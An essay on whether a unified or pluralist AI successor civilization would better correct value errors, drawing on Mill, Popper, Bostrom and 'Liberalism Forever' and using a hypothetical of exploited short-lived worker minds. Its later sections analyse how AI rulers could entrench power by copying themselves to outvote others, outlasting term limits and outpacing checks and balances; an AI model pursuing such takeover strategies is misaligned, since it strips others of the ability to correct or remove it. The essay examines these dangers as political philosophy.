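# Many Agents or One: Which AI Successor Civilization Could Better Correct Its Own Value Errors?

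## What the question is and what its terms mean

An AI successor civilization is a future society in which artificial minds hold most of the decision-making power that humans hold now. These minds might govern as one coordinated agent or as many independent ones, and either way, some of their values may be mistaken. It is an open question which arrangement would be better at finding and correcting those mistakes. *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of democratically governed market economies, claims that democratic institutions can go on correcting errors even in the far future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to favour a single agent in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which argues that some coordination problems, such as arms races, may have no solution while many independent agencies share the highest level of decision-making.

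Suppose the artificial minds that run a civilization create billions of smaller minds to do its routine work. Each worker exists only for the few hours its task takes. The governing minds hold that a mind matters morally only if it can plan a life and revise the plan. The workers can't, so nobody gives moral weight to what happens to them. If the workers feel distress, and feeling distress is enough to make them matter, then the civilization is doing something terrible on an enormous scale while believing it is doing nothing wrong. What would have to happen for it to find out and stop?

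*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cautions that minds like these workers remain largely hypothetical, but the worry about them is still serious. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that machines with conscious experiences, desires and a capacity for reasoning could have moral status. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median estimate of 90 percent that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The respondents predicted wide disagreement over the moral interests of such systems and expected the public to badly underestimate their capacity for welfare. The sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. The respondents also had a human public in mind, and artificial rulers might judge better or worse than humans would.

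### Value error, value drift and lock-in

The civilization in the example makes a value error, which is a mistake about what is worth pursuing or who matters, rather than about facts or means. Its rulers could have a perfect record of every worker's inner states and still go wrong, because they apply the wrong test for who matters. Human philosophers have not agreed on the right test either. Most of the discussion ties the moral status of AI systems to sentience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that this is backwards and emphasizes the ability to reason, to act morally and to pursue one's own vision of the good. If one of these views is right, a civilization that bases its laws on the other may mistreat whole classes of minds without making any factual error.

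Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, lists many kinds of moral mistake a human society can make. It can be wrong about who has moral standing or, if right about that, about what harms them, or, if right about both, about how to weigh one individual's claims against another's. The number of possible mistakes is itself a reason to doubt that a society has avoided them all. Someone who is 95 percent sure about each of 15 independent practices should be only about 46 percent sure that none of them is a catastrophe, since 0.95 to the power of 15 is roughly 0.46. Williams also argues that because nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots, the present one probably has them too. This historical argument applies less well to artificial minds, which have no such record, though they may inherit some human blind spots. The probability argument still applies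 fully, unless the successor has good reason to be almost certain about everything it does.

"Error" can mean two things. A civilization may fail by the standards it would itself hold if it knew the facts, had heard the arguments and had removed its inconsistencies, or it may fail by an independent standard, one that holds whatever anyone thinks. Williams writes for readers who accept an independent standard, and grants that a relativist would deny there is any objective morality to violate. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that if humans and AI agreed on very few moral statements, this would not count against universal moral truth, because either side could be badly mistaken. The two readings sometimes conflict. If the rulers thought everything through and still excluded the workers, they would be in error only by the independent standard. The question arises on both readings, because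 a civilization can act on values other than those it ought to act on, and can be better or worse at correcting this.

Value drift is a change in values that is not guided by reasons or evidence. For example, the rulers may once have taken the workers' interests into account, but lost that concern over many rounds of copying and retraining without anyone arguing against it. Drift could also produce a better value by luck, but that would not be correction, since the next round of drift could as easily undo it. Williams similarly says that societies that change without first recognizing what they are doing wrong are as likely to change for the worse as for the better.

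Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change a civilization's values or institutions any longer, or the chance of changing them is negligible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, a state that civilization is "extremely unlikely to ever leave". It lists decisions about the treatment and legal rights of digital beings, the central issue in the workers' case, among the things that could lock in once artificial general intelligence exists. *What is lock in*, a survey of the term, settles on a looser definition, any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, which would include the Great Wall of China. The stricter definition is the useful one for studying error correction, because a civilization that holds a bad value for ten thousand years and then gives it up in response to an argument has still corrected it.

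Humans have tried something like this. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out later amendments on the matter. Williams offers it as an example of what not to do.

Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. *What is lock in* summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's classification of permanent dystopias into three kinds. In the first, a small group forces its preferred world on everybody else. In the second, people want the world they have, but are misguided. In the third, people don't want their world but find it almost impossible to coordinate on changing it.

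### One power or several, alike or different

Bostrom calls the unified arrangement a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By definition, a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

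Bostrom's singleton can take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. It could also have no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count them, together with those values, as one agency. A self-enforcing moral code could create a singleton too. Its followers would favour one another, giving others a reason to join until everyone followed it. But the code would have to prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. According to the EA Forum's short entry on the term, a singleton requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

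A singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A superintelligent machine might only enforce a few background conditions, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it, and might even protect dissent. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would resemble a large human bureaucracy, rigid and always expanding its control, though some would.

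Pluralism here means the opposite arrangement, in which there are several independent powers at the top level and none can overrule all the others. (In ethics, pluralism is the separate view that there are many basic values.) The number of top-level powers can vary independently of internal diversity, which is how far the agents under one power differ in values, beliefs and methods.

| | Agents much alike | Agents very different |
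|---|---|---|
| One top-level power | A superintelligent machine that fills every office with exact copies of itself | A world republic of artificial minds with rival parties, faiths and schools of research |
| Several top-level powers | Twelve rival states, with copies of one mind running all of them | Twelve independent states, each with its own quarrelling factions and schools |

The twelve states could end up under copies of one mind, since twelve governments could easily pick the same capable mind and digital agents can, as *Beyond Existential Risk* notes, make exact copies of themselves. If the copies all cared about the same outcome and worked towards it together, they would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since common values are one of his routes to it. They stay rivals only if each copy wants its own state to come out ahead. Even as rivals they reason identically, so all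 twelve governments hold the same opinion on the question of the workers, and an observer who counted governments would mistake their unanimity for strong evidence.

Powers can also be internally uniform but differ from one another. For instance, twelve machine autocrats could have twelve different value systems, so that each has critics only outside its own territory.

### The four steps of correction

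Correcting a value error takes four steps. Someone suggests an alternative (proposal), someone notices that the existing practice is wrong (detection), those with power agree to change or are forced to (acceptance), and conduct changes (repair). Williams's similar account divides the task into recognizing the wrong and implementing the change. For recognition, he wants a society in which new ideas arise, people can tell good ones from bad ones, and the good ones spread widely. In his example, a philosopher may know that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to build a net that spares them. Dolphins don't benefit until the three combine what they know and the conclusion reaches the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them.

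In the workers' case, proposal means that some mind suggests distress might be enough for moral standing, and detection means that somebody shows the workers feel distress and the rulers' test is wrong. The workers' own testimony may not settle the matter. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a minority of digital minds to deny, systematically and falsely, that they have experiences, and a civilization that designs its workers could design them to do so. Acceptance can fail even when the argument is sound and public. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that a dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might arrange never to learn it. Repair also takes effort. In Williams's example, a society that decides to give up animal farming has to find new work for half a million people in the meat industry. A civilization that built its whole economy on uncounted minds would have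 far more to dismantle, and might owe compensation too.

Twelve varied states would probably do well at proposal, since one of their many factions is likely to take up the workers' cause. They would do reasonably well at detection, because a state that treated its workers differently would give the others a point of comparison. But each state would then have to be persuaded separately, and the first to give up free labour would lose an advantage that its rivals kept. Bostrom lists several ways a divided world limits the damage when one state goes wrong: competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, people may emigrate, and better societies nearby may inspire reform. Competitors are more likely to overtake a state whose mistakes weaken it, but exploiting workers whose interests don't count may well make a state stronger.

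The single machine with its copies has the opposite strength and weakness. Every reasoner in the civilization has the same blind spot, so the idea may never come up. If it did come up and the machine was persuaded, the machine could end the practice everywhere with one order. Twelve rival states run by copies of one mind would have both weaknesses, because nobody would raise the idea and nobody could end the practice in every state.

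Since every step has to succeed, the chance of correction is the product of four chances, each conditional on the steps before it. In an invented example, the twelve varied states have chances of 0.9 for proposal, 0.8 for detection, 0.5 for acceptance and 0.2 for repair, while the single machine has 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Both products are 0.072. More critics would barely help the twelve states, because even if proposal were certain, their chance of correction would rise only to 0.08. Raising repair from 0.2 to 0.8 would instead quadruple their original chance. For the machine, nearly all the room for improvement is in proposal.

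A civilization can also try more than once to correct its values, until they lock in. If the chance of correction were 0.072 per century, and each century were independent of the last, the chance over a thousand years would be about 53 percent. If values locked in after the first century, it would stay at about 7 percent. Assuming independence overstates the chance for both arrangements, perhaps more so for the machine, because its copies would carry the same blind spot from one century into the next.

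## The argument that fallible societies need open criticism

The claim in *Liberalism Forever* that democratic institutions can go on correcting errors belongs to an older line of argument. That argument starts from fallibilism, the view that any belief may be mistaken, however sure its holder feels. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of it in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he asks what a society loses when it silences an opinion.

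### From silenced opinions to removable rulers

If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct their error. If it is partly true, which Mill thinks is more common, they lose the part of the truth that the prevailing view leaves out. Even if it is wholly false, people who hold the true view stop hearing objections to it, so they forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means, and repeat it by rote.

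Suppose the civilization with the short-lived workers bans the claim that distress is enough for moral standing. The claim may be correct, or each side may be partly right if distress and the ability to plan both matter. Even if the rulers are right to test for planning, minds that have never heard the test challenged won't know why planning matters, and may misapply the test to a new kind of mind that plans in an unfamiliar way.

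Mill considers the objection that governments already act on fallible judgement when they levy taxes or go to war, so they may also do so when they ban a harmful doctrine. He replies that people are entitled to act on an opinion only because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. People can still criticize a bad tax, but banning an opinion silences those who could have shown that the ban was a mistake.

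A wise and kind ruler has the same problem. Mill's example is Marcus Aurelius, who held absolute power over most of the world the Romans knew and whom Mill considers the most enlightened man of his age. He persecuted Christianity out of a sense of duty, because he believed that reverence for the old gods held society together. Whether or not one shares Mill's high opinion of Christianity, the emperor's intelligence and good will didn't make him realize that he might be wrong.

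In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) built a theory of government on the same possibility. He complains that political philosophers since Plato have asked who should rule and given answers such as "the wisest", although nobody has a reliable way to find wise rulers. Popper asks instead how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. He calls a government democratic if the ruled can get rid of it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they could remove it only by a successful revolution. A majority vote doesn't prove that a policy is right, and the losers may keep arguing until they reverse it. For that reason, he would rather accept a bad policy in a democracy than submit to even a wise tyrant.

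He prefers piecemeal reform for much the same reason. A reformer who changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the penal system, can see what the change did and adjust it without much difficulty. Someone who rebuilds everything from a blueprint can't easily tell which change caused which result, and has to ignore many complaints to finish, including those from which he could have learned that the plan was failing.

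Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, objects that some problems are so intertwined that solving one makes another worse. The book compares possible societies to a landscape where higher ground represents a society that works better. A walker who only steps uphill may end up on top of a small hill and never reach the mountain. An economy that runs on uncounted minds might be on such a hill. If paying the workers, with everything else unchanged, would bankrupt their employers, then each reform tried alone will look like a failure. Alexander would plan for the linked problems together, which is still much less than rebuilding a society. This is a fair amendment, but it makes results harder to trace to particular reforms, which was part of the appeal of piecemeal reform.

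The physicist David Deutsch adopts Popper's criterion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and applies it to policies as well as rulers. Good institutions make it easy to detect bad rulers and policies and remove them without violence. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2021), he says that correcting the errors in a political system matters much more than getting the system right in the first place. He also thinks elections are only a small part of how a society corrects its errors. In his view, if a society simply introduced voting, 51 percent of the people would vote to dispossess the other 49 percent, but this doesn't happen where voting has developed gradually among institutions of criticism.

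### The argument step by step

The case that emerges from these writers has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Any authority may be wrong, about values as well as facts.
2. No authority can list its own errors.
3. Critics find errors that the authority misses.
4. Critics need protection, and a way to make their criticism count.
5. So power should be divided, or those who hold it should be removable.

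The first premise is hard to deny. Mill argues that people can be as wrong about whether a doctrine is useful as about whether it is true, so a ruler can't escape the premise by calling the official doctrine too useful to question. He concedes that the number of undisputed truths will grow as humanity progresses, and that mathematics has no other side to hear. A very advanced civilization might therefore gain less from dissent than Victorian England did, provided that its settled opinions are true. But its members' agreement would feel the same to them if those opinions were false.

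The second premise holds in a narrow sense, since anyone who could name one of their own false beliefs would already have stopped believing it. But people do catch their own mistakes by checking, and a ruler can often guess where mistakes are likely. Popper doubts that this is enough. People are afraid to complain to a dictator, so even a benevolent one struggles to find out whether his measures are working. In Alexander's example from Soviet central planning, if the plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make the other 200. Someone could detect that mistake by counting the extra coffins, but a mistaken value may leave no such visible evidence.

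### Can criticism find a mistaken value?

That is the main difficulty with the third premise. In Popper's account of science, a theory earns trust by surviving tests that could have refuted it. If an astronomer's theory puts a planet in one part of the sky and it turns up in another, that counts against the theory. No observation could count in the same way against the rulers' belief that only minds able to plan a life matter. Popper concedes that there is no rational method for determining an ultimate aim, only, if anything, a kind of intuition, and that people with rival blueprints for society will therefore end up using force. A terminal value is an ultimate aim, so on this view criticism would fail to correct the deepest value errors.

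Popper's solution is to argue about evils rather than ideals. People who are suffering can say so, and others can hardly deny that they wouldn't want to change places. In *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, Shearmur (2023) reads him as hoping that people with quite different ideals could still agree on what is unacceptable. They often can, but in the workers' case the dispute is over whose suffering counts, and a ruler who thinks the workers don't matter has no reason to consult them.

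A better reply is that much criticism needs no observation. A critic can work out what a principle implies and compare that with a judgement the other side holds more firmly than the principle. Suppose one of the rulers breaks down and can't plan anything for a week. If the others think it would be wrong to torment it during that week, then the present ability to plan can't be the only thing that matters. They could amend the test to cover minds that will regain the ability, and the critic would then look for a case against the amended test. This is much like testing a theory, and it fits Deutsch's general view of knowledge. He said on Conversations with Tyler that even the rules of inference in mathematics are conjectures without a secure foundation, and that all argument consists of proposing ideas and criticizing their rivals.

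The likeness has a limit, though, because the rulers could also escape the contradiction by deciding that tormenting their broken-down colleague is fine. They would then be consistent, and a critic who found this monstrous would have no contradiction left to point out. Criticism works well on values that conflict with their holder's other commitments or depend on a false factual belief, but much less well on values that are consistent, well informed and wrong by an independent standard. The fallibilist argument is therefore stronger on the first of the two readings of "error" than on the second.

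### Do better arguments win?

Critics might also find the fault but lose the debate to someone with a catchier idea. Mill was less optimistic about this than his reputation suggests. He calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and says the authorities crushed at least twenty outbreaks of the Reformation before Luther. He admits that even free debate often makes partisans more stubborn and benefits calmer bystanders instead. *The Beginning of Infinity* distinguishes ideas that spread because people examine them and find them good from ideas that spread by disabling people's critical faculties. According to Alexander, fear and the need for approval both disable these faculties, and social media companies profit from the need for approval. Shearmur, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, says that people don't take easily to criticism, and that free speech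 alone won't create a forum where people judge ideas on their merits.

Suppose a civilization reconsiders the same value every generation. When its answer is false, debate replaces it with the true one 10 percent of the time, and when its answer is true, debate replaces it with a false one 5 percent of the time. In the long run, it will hold the true answer in two thirds of generations, since 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) is about 0.67. If catchiness alone decided debates and the two rates were equal, it would hold the true answer only half the time, and open discussion would be another source of value drift.

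For open criticism to help, better arguments must win more often than worse ones, though not every time. Mill and Popper support this with historical cases rather than measurements. Mill thinks truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering a true opinion until nobody manages to suppress it. But people can also rediscover an attractive falsehood. Truth gains an edge only if close examination reveals contradictions and contrary facts more often for false opinions than for true ones, which is easier to believe about medicine than about ultimate values.

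### Protection and its limits

The protection in the fourth premise mainly helps with proposal and detection. Legal protection may not be enough because, as Mill observed, employers who refuse to hire heretics silence them about as effectively as prisons do.

Getting criticism accepted takes more than protecting critics, because a ruler can leave them unharmed and still ignore them. Shearmur complains that existing democracies have no good way of conveying citizens' criticisms, as opposed to their feelings, to policymakers. A government can learn from an election that voters are unhappy, but not which argument was right. Elections also give leverage only to those who vote. The workers have no vote, so even a government that is easy to remove would lose office over them only if enough voters cared.

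A society that protects critics must also decide whether to protect those who want to abolish that protection. In a note to his seventh chapter, Popper describes a "paradox of tolerance". If a society tolerates everyone, including people determined to end tolerance, those people may succeed. But an authority that decides which opinions are too intolerant to allow seems to claim the infallibility that Mill says nobody has.

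Yascha Mounk, in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, replies that Popper did not advocate censorship. James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, quoted in China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies*, think he drew the line at force. On their reading, a society should hear intolerant ideas and refuse only attempts to shut down debate with violence. This answers most of the objection, because a court can establish that someone used violence without ruling on whether their opinions are true. The reading is slightly generous to Popper, who would also have made incitement to intolerance a crime.

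*On the Paradox of Tolerance* adds that if liberals were philosophically inconsistent, they would not be alone, because Popper thought every theory of sovereignty was inconsistent. If the wisest ruled, they might decide it was wise to hand power to the morally best, who might hand it to the majority, who might choose a tyrant. The practical danger is that a government will accuse inconvenient critics of plotting violence, so someone other than the government needs to judge the accusation.

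### Protected critics and sovereign powers

The conclusion is that power should be divided or removable, but these two goals can conflict. In his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch defended Britain's first-past-the-post elections, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. He thinks this system corrects errors better than proportional representation, which he says leads to coalitions that give small parties too much power and turn politics into bargaining. Cowen suggested that coalition partners monitor one another and know more than voters do. Deutsch answered that particular cases can't settle the question because there is no control group. Their disagreement was about how to arrange power within a single state.

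The four premises don't require more than one state. A state can protect critics through independent courts and let citizens remove their rulers through elections, and a world republic could do both while remaining a singleton. Popper even hoped for institutions that would restrict independent states by preventing armed aggression between them, as existing institutions prevent crime within them. He didn't think this was a very difficult problem.

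The argument for protecting critics supports having several sovereign powers only if no single power will reliably go on protecting its critics. There is some reason to believe this. Popper admits that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof and that a majority can vote its own democratic institutions away. He takes some comfort that even the most powerful tyrant depends on secret police and henchmen and must make concessions to them. He expects this check to last as long as "men remain human", but a machine that filled every office with copies of itself might not face it.

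Mill's history of persecution also gives the premise some support, although he doesn't use it that way. He says rulers rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire, but they had no authority over England, where it survived. A single persecuting government over all of Europe might have eliminated it there too. Having several sovereign powers can therefore give critics somewhere to flee when one stops tolerating criticism, as long as they don't all persecute the same opinion. This helps the workers less, because they can't leave and their rulers need not listen to an exile.

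## Whether the open-society argument holds for artificial minds

Mill, Popper and Deutsch were thinking of humans, who die, raise children slowly and can't copy themselves. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib ask how much of the case for open societies would still hold if many citizens differed from humans in these ways.

### Which arguments survive

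They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy one at a time, work out what each assumes, and ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would make the assumption false. They compare institutions and leave open what the best future would look like. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt also argues that people who give great weight to the distant future should be liberals, particularly if they are unsure about facts and morality.

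Goldstein and Salib think markets survive largely intact. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit: people have it but can't put it into words. They reveal it when they choose what to buy at a given price. Goldstein and Salib grant that computers can process far more data than any earlier planner could, but they doubt a planner could get at tacit knowledge without letting people choose.

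The arguments for democracy hold less consistently for artificial minds. One argument is that voting pools information. If each of 101 independent voters picks the better of two options 60 percent of the time, their majority picks it about 98 percent of the time, a gain of 38 percentage points. If technology makes each voter right 99 percent of the time, the majority can add at most one point. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect this argument to weaken as individual predictions improve.

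But a civilization can predict perfectly and still have the wrong values, and by the same arithmetic, majority voting may then make its value judgments less accurate. If each of 101 voters had only a 40 percent chance of judging correctly that the short-lived workers matter, the majority would be right about 2 percent of the time.

Another argument is that a leader who needs the support of millions can't afford to bribe them individually, and does better to spend on public goods such as roads and research. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this to change with artificial minds. The vote also lets a rich elite make a believable promise to share its wealth. Without it, the poor would expect the elite to break the promise as soon as the danger of revolt had passed. It is uncertain whether this second argument holds for artificial minds, because new technology could make revolts easier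 or harder. A wider variety of minds would make peaceful compromise more valuable.

They think one argument, error correction, may grow stronger. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, without knowing which policy is best. The far future could take a wider range of paths than any past era, which makes good policies harder to choose in advance, and a ruler who lived for thousands of years could keep a bad policy in place for much longer. Both possibilities make a regular way of removing rulers more valuable.

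This shows only that a civilization would need error correction more, not that elections would still provide it. The conditions that increase the need may also make elections less able to correct errors.

### Errors that voters don't feel

Voters can tell that something has gone wrong when there is a famine or a lost war. The suffering of unpaid workers is different because voters benefit from it. Suppose voters judge a government only by whether times are good, and unpaid labour provides 30 percent of their income. They will keep a government that allows the practice. If a reforming government ends it, their incomes fall by 30 percent, they vote that government out, and the next one brings the practice back.

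*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a less extreme case. Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an adult human's, can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. Others occasionally promote her well-being when it suits their economic incentives. The paper argues that this exclusion plausibly wrongs her, since she has a significant interest in having a say in the rules she lives under. Emma could at least complain, which the workers may be unable to do.

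Markets have the same gap. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people harmed by an activity could strike an efficient deal with those who profit from it, whoever held the legal rights at the start. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining cheaper. But the workers own nothing and can't sign contracts, so cheaper bargaining among everyone else doesn't help them.

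Giving the victims a vote is an obvious response. In an interview about *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib favoured extending the franchise to AIs with their own values. That would help Emma, but someone must first decide which minds qualify, which is what the workers' rulers have got wrong. *Artificial Persons* proposes that if an agent's moral competence and autonomy look just like a human's, others should presume that it is their equal, without testing its inner life. Even this generous rule might exclude the workers, because it depends on capacities that a person exercises over a complete life. According to the paper, a language model instance that lasts only several minutes could be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

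The workers' remaining hope is that voters come to care about them. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that people will avoid learning moral truths that conflict with what they want. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone who wants influence has to face counterarguments. A visionary who retreats to the desert to keep his beliefs pure may die there without followers, but if he preaches to strangers, he risks hearing a convincing reply. If open exchange favours true ideas over catchy ones, values should therefore improve.

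This reply is weaker for artificial minds, because an artificial preacher could win converts without risking its own beliefs. It could send out a copy of itself and delete the copy if it came back persuaded of other views.

Goldstein and Salib are not convinced that moral progress is an especially "load-bearing" part of their defence of liberalism, because markets can make people better off even when buyers and sellers are selfish. They treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and they admit that permanently fixed values would be more worrying if things like pleasure or friendship mattered in their own right. They would still choose liberalism if it achieved only a tenth of the physically possible value, as long as nothing else did better.

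So their defence could succeed without showing that liberal societies correct their deepest errors. A society could be rich, peaceful and better than every available alternative, yet never find out that its workers suffer. Whether it finds out depends on moral progress, which they mostly do not discuss.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein puts much more weight on moral reflection. In an interview summarized by the research organization Forethought, he argues that locking in current human values would be catastrophic, and that the most likely route to a great future is handing high-stakes decisions to AIs that people trust to do moral philosophy. Such AIs might recognize the workers' claims long before an electorate did. But if they had the same blind spot as the rulers, the handoff would only increase its influence.

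### The human features that open societies rely on

Death eventually removes every human ruler. The successor may be no better, but the change gives a failed policy another chance to end. An artificial ruler might never die. Elections could still remove it, but that would achieve little if a copy of it took over. A term limit would have to cover all copies of a mind together, or a president could serve two terms and its copy could win the next election.

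The deaths of ordinary citizens matter too, because younger people can grow up with opinions their grandparents would have rejected. In an electorate that lives forever, reformers have to persuade the existing majority and can't wait for a new generation to replace it. Goldstein and Salib see a benefit in long life, since a being that expects to live for millennia has a selfish reason to care about the distant future. But that reason covers only the being's own future, and the workers won't live past this evening.

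New AI agents might not bring new opinions either. *Governance by Design* (2026), a blueprint for internet-wide societies of AI agents, includes an institution that passes values on to newly created agents to prevent drift between generations. If the founding values were mistaken, this institution would pass on the mistake too.

Human knowledge is spread across many people, which gives rulers a reason to let people make their own decisions and to listen to them. Artificial minds may be easier to read. A ruler that could inspect its subjects' memories and preferences would depend less on markets and complaints for information, and might discover distress that a human government would miss. It could also identify dissenters before they voiced any disagreement.

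Inspection would still have limits. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, some of the information doesn't exist until a person faces a real choice, so a ruler couldn't read it beforehand. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that different minds are sensitive to different risks and injuries, so a diverse society can detect errors that no single way of thinking would catch. The theory has no experimental support, but if it is right, a ruler would learn little from reading a billion minds that all overlook the same thing.

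Dissatisfied humans can often emigrate, which gives their government a reason to treat them better. A mind that runs on someone else's hardware can't leave. It might send a copy abroad, but the original would stay behind under the same treatment. Registration could make even sending a copy harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, would ban copying without registration and allow rules requiring registered agents to report any unregistered ones they meet. These measures make sense if the aim is to hold someone responsible for what each copy does, but under an unjust government, the reporting requirement would make law-abiding agents inform on refugees.

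Finally, no human is strong enough to rule alone, and Popper counted on this weakness in tyrants. In the interview about *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib discuss how advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive, because loyal AI officials and soldiers could replace the human supporters a ruler now needs. *Liberalism Forever* adds that AI agents may have their own goals and come into conflict with leaders, though a ruler's obedient copies would not.

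Speed could make power even more unequal. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. A government with a huge, fast AI workforce might get around them. For example, a court that takes six months to reach a judgment can't do much about officials who get through a decade's work in that time.

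These checks are under strain even among humans. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, just over a quarter of humanity lives in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016. A change in one very populous country can greatly affect that figure, so the decline may exaggerate how many countries have changed. But the essay also reports that twice as many countries are sliding towards autocracy as are moving towards democracy.

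### When voters can copy themselves

Goldstein and Salib point out that artificial minds could break democracy because they may be cheap to create and their creators may be able to choose their preferences. Human reproduction is slow and expensive, and parents have little control over their children's politics.

If a bloc starts with a share *s* of the votes and doubles its numbers *n* times while the number of other voters stays fixed, its share becomes 2ⁿ*s* / (2ⁿ*s* + 1 − *s*). It has a majority once 2ⁿ is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. A bloc that starts with 1 percent is outnumbered 99 to 1, so it needs seven doublings, which multiply its numbers by 128.

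| Bloc's starting share | Doublings needed for a majority | Share it then holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 | 64 percent |
| 1 percent | 7 | 56 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 51 percent |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 51 percent |
| One mind among 10 billion | 34 | 63 percent |

If the number of copies doubled every day, one mind could outvote ten billion others in just under five weeks. The supply of hardware would probably slow the copying, but then, as Goldstein and Salib point out, whoever could buy the most computing power would get the most votes. That buyer might need to run the copies only on election day.

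Copying voters would also undermine the other arguments for democracy. A leader who owed a majority to the owner of the copies could keep that owner happy with private favours and neglect public services such as roads. Voters could no longer expect to remove a bad government, because it could create more supporters than it had lost.

Voting might still be worth protecting for reasons besides the information it gathers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that voting makes people's equality concrete and transparent. But this requires an agreed way of counting people. If a mind splits into a thousand copies for an afternoon and then deletes all but one, it is hard to say whether fairness requires one vote or a thousand.

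### Remedies and their costs

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies, and say that the best choice depends on facts nobody knows yet, including whether the AIs have welfare. One remedy is to deny the vote to AIs designed to do a particular person's bidding, since their votes would only duplicate that person's. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) instead gives each citizen one AI delegate that votes as its owner prefers, so extra bots would bring no extra votes. Both rules work only if the list of citizens is already right. The first would exclude the workers, whose makers designed them to serve, even though they most need a vote.

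Another remedy is to cap the share of the vote that AIs can hold. If 100 million ruling minds capped the vote of 10 billion workers at 10 percent of the total, each worker's vote would be worth 1/900 of a ruler's. The cap would stop anyone from taking over by manufacturing voters, but it would also stop mistreated workers from voting to end their mistreatment. In a civilization where every voter is artificial, the cap would have to apply to families of copies instead. A bloc could then evade it by altering each copy slightly and claiming that each belonged to a new family.

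The law could also limit reproduction itself, but this would need close policing. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registration scheme for this, in which each copy would belong to a collection under one responsible legal person, who could be liable even for unregistered copies. It acknowledges that a growing collection can refer problems to that person faster than anyone could review them. A limit also works only where someone enforces it, so several independent powers would have to agree on it, while a singleton could impose it everywhere.

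Goldstein and Salib also mention a rule that new minds must vary randomly in ideology. Nobody could then buy a loyal bloc, and the civilization would get more varied proposals. But someone has to set the range of variation, and the view that the workers matter might fall outside it.

Alternatively, creators might be required to give every new mind basic liberal values. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI built to promote human flourishing could push its users towards a limited set of values through hidden assumptions. They recommend many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. They are writing about AI that serves humans, but the danger seems greater when a designer chooses what a future voter will believe.

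Many of these rules would probably have to go into a constitution, like the US Bill of Rights, so that a bloc that won one election couldn't repeal them. But the error-correction argument relies on every policy being provisional, and entrenchment protects bad rules just as well as good ones. The Corwin Amendment, for example, would have protected slavery in the states that allowed it. If the constitution guaranteed rights only to minds that can plan a life, the workers' defenders would need far more than a majority to change it.

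Some parties might also reject such rules. Goldstein and Salib argue that all parties should prefer them if gaming the vote is costly, the outcome is uncertain, and the contest could destroy the benefits of democracy. This is plausible while nobody knows who would win. A bloc that already had most of the computing power would have much less reason to agree, so the parties would have to adopt the rules early.

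### Institutions designed for artificial agents

Several recent proposals design institutions for AI agents from the start, rather than only adjusting voting rights. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents debate and vote on rules and write them as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out their own terms. Humans judge disputes. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that reputation and punishment work poorly on agents whose operators can copy or replace them. He would hold identifiable human or organizational operators accountable, keep records of which model each agent runs on, and let humans choose the overall goals.

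These safeguards depend on humans with authority over the agents. In an AI successor civilization, the judges and operators would also be AIs, and they might have the same flaws as the agents.

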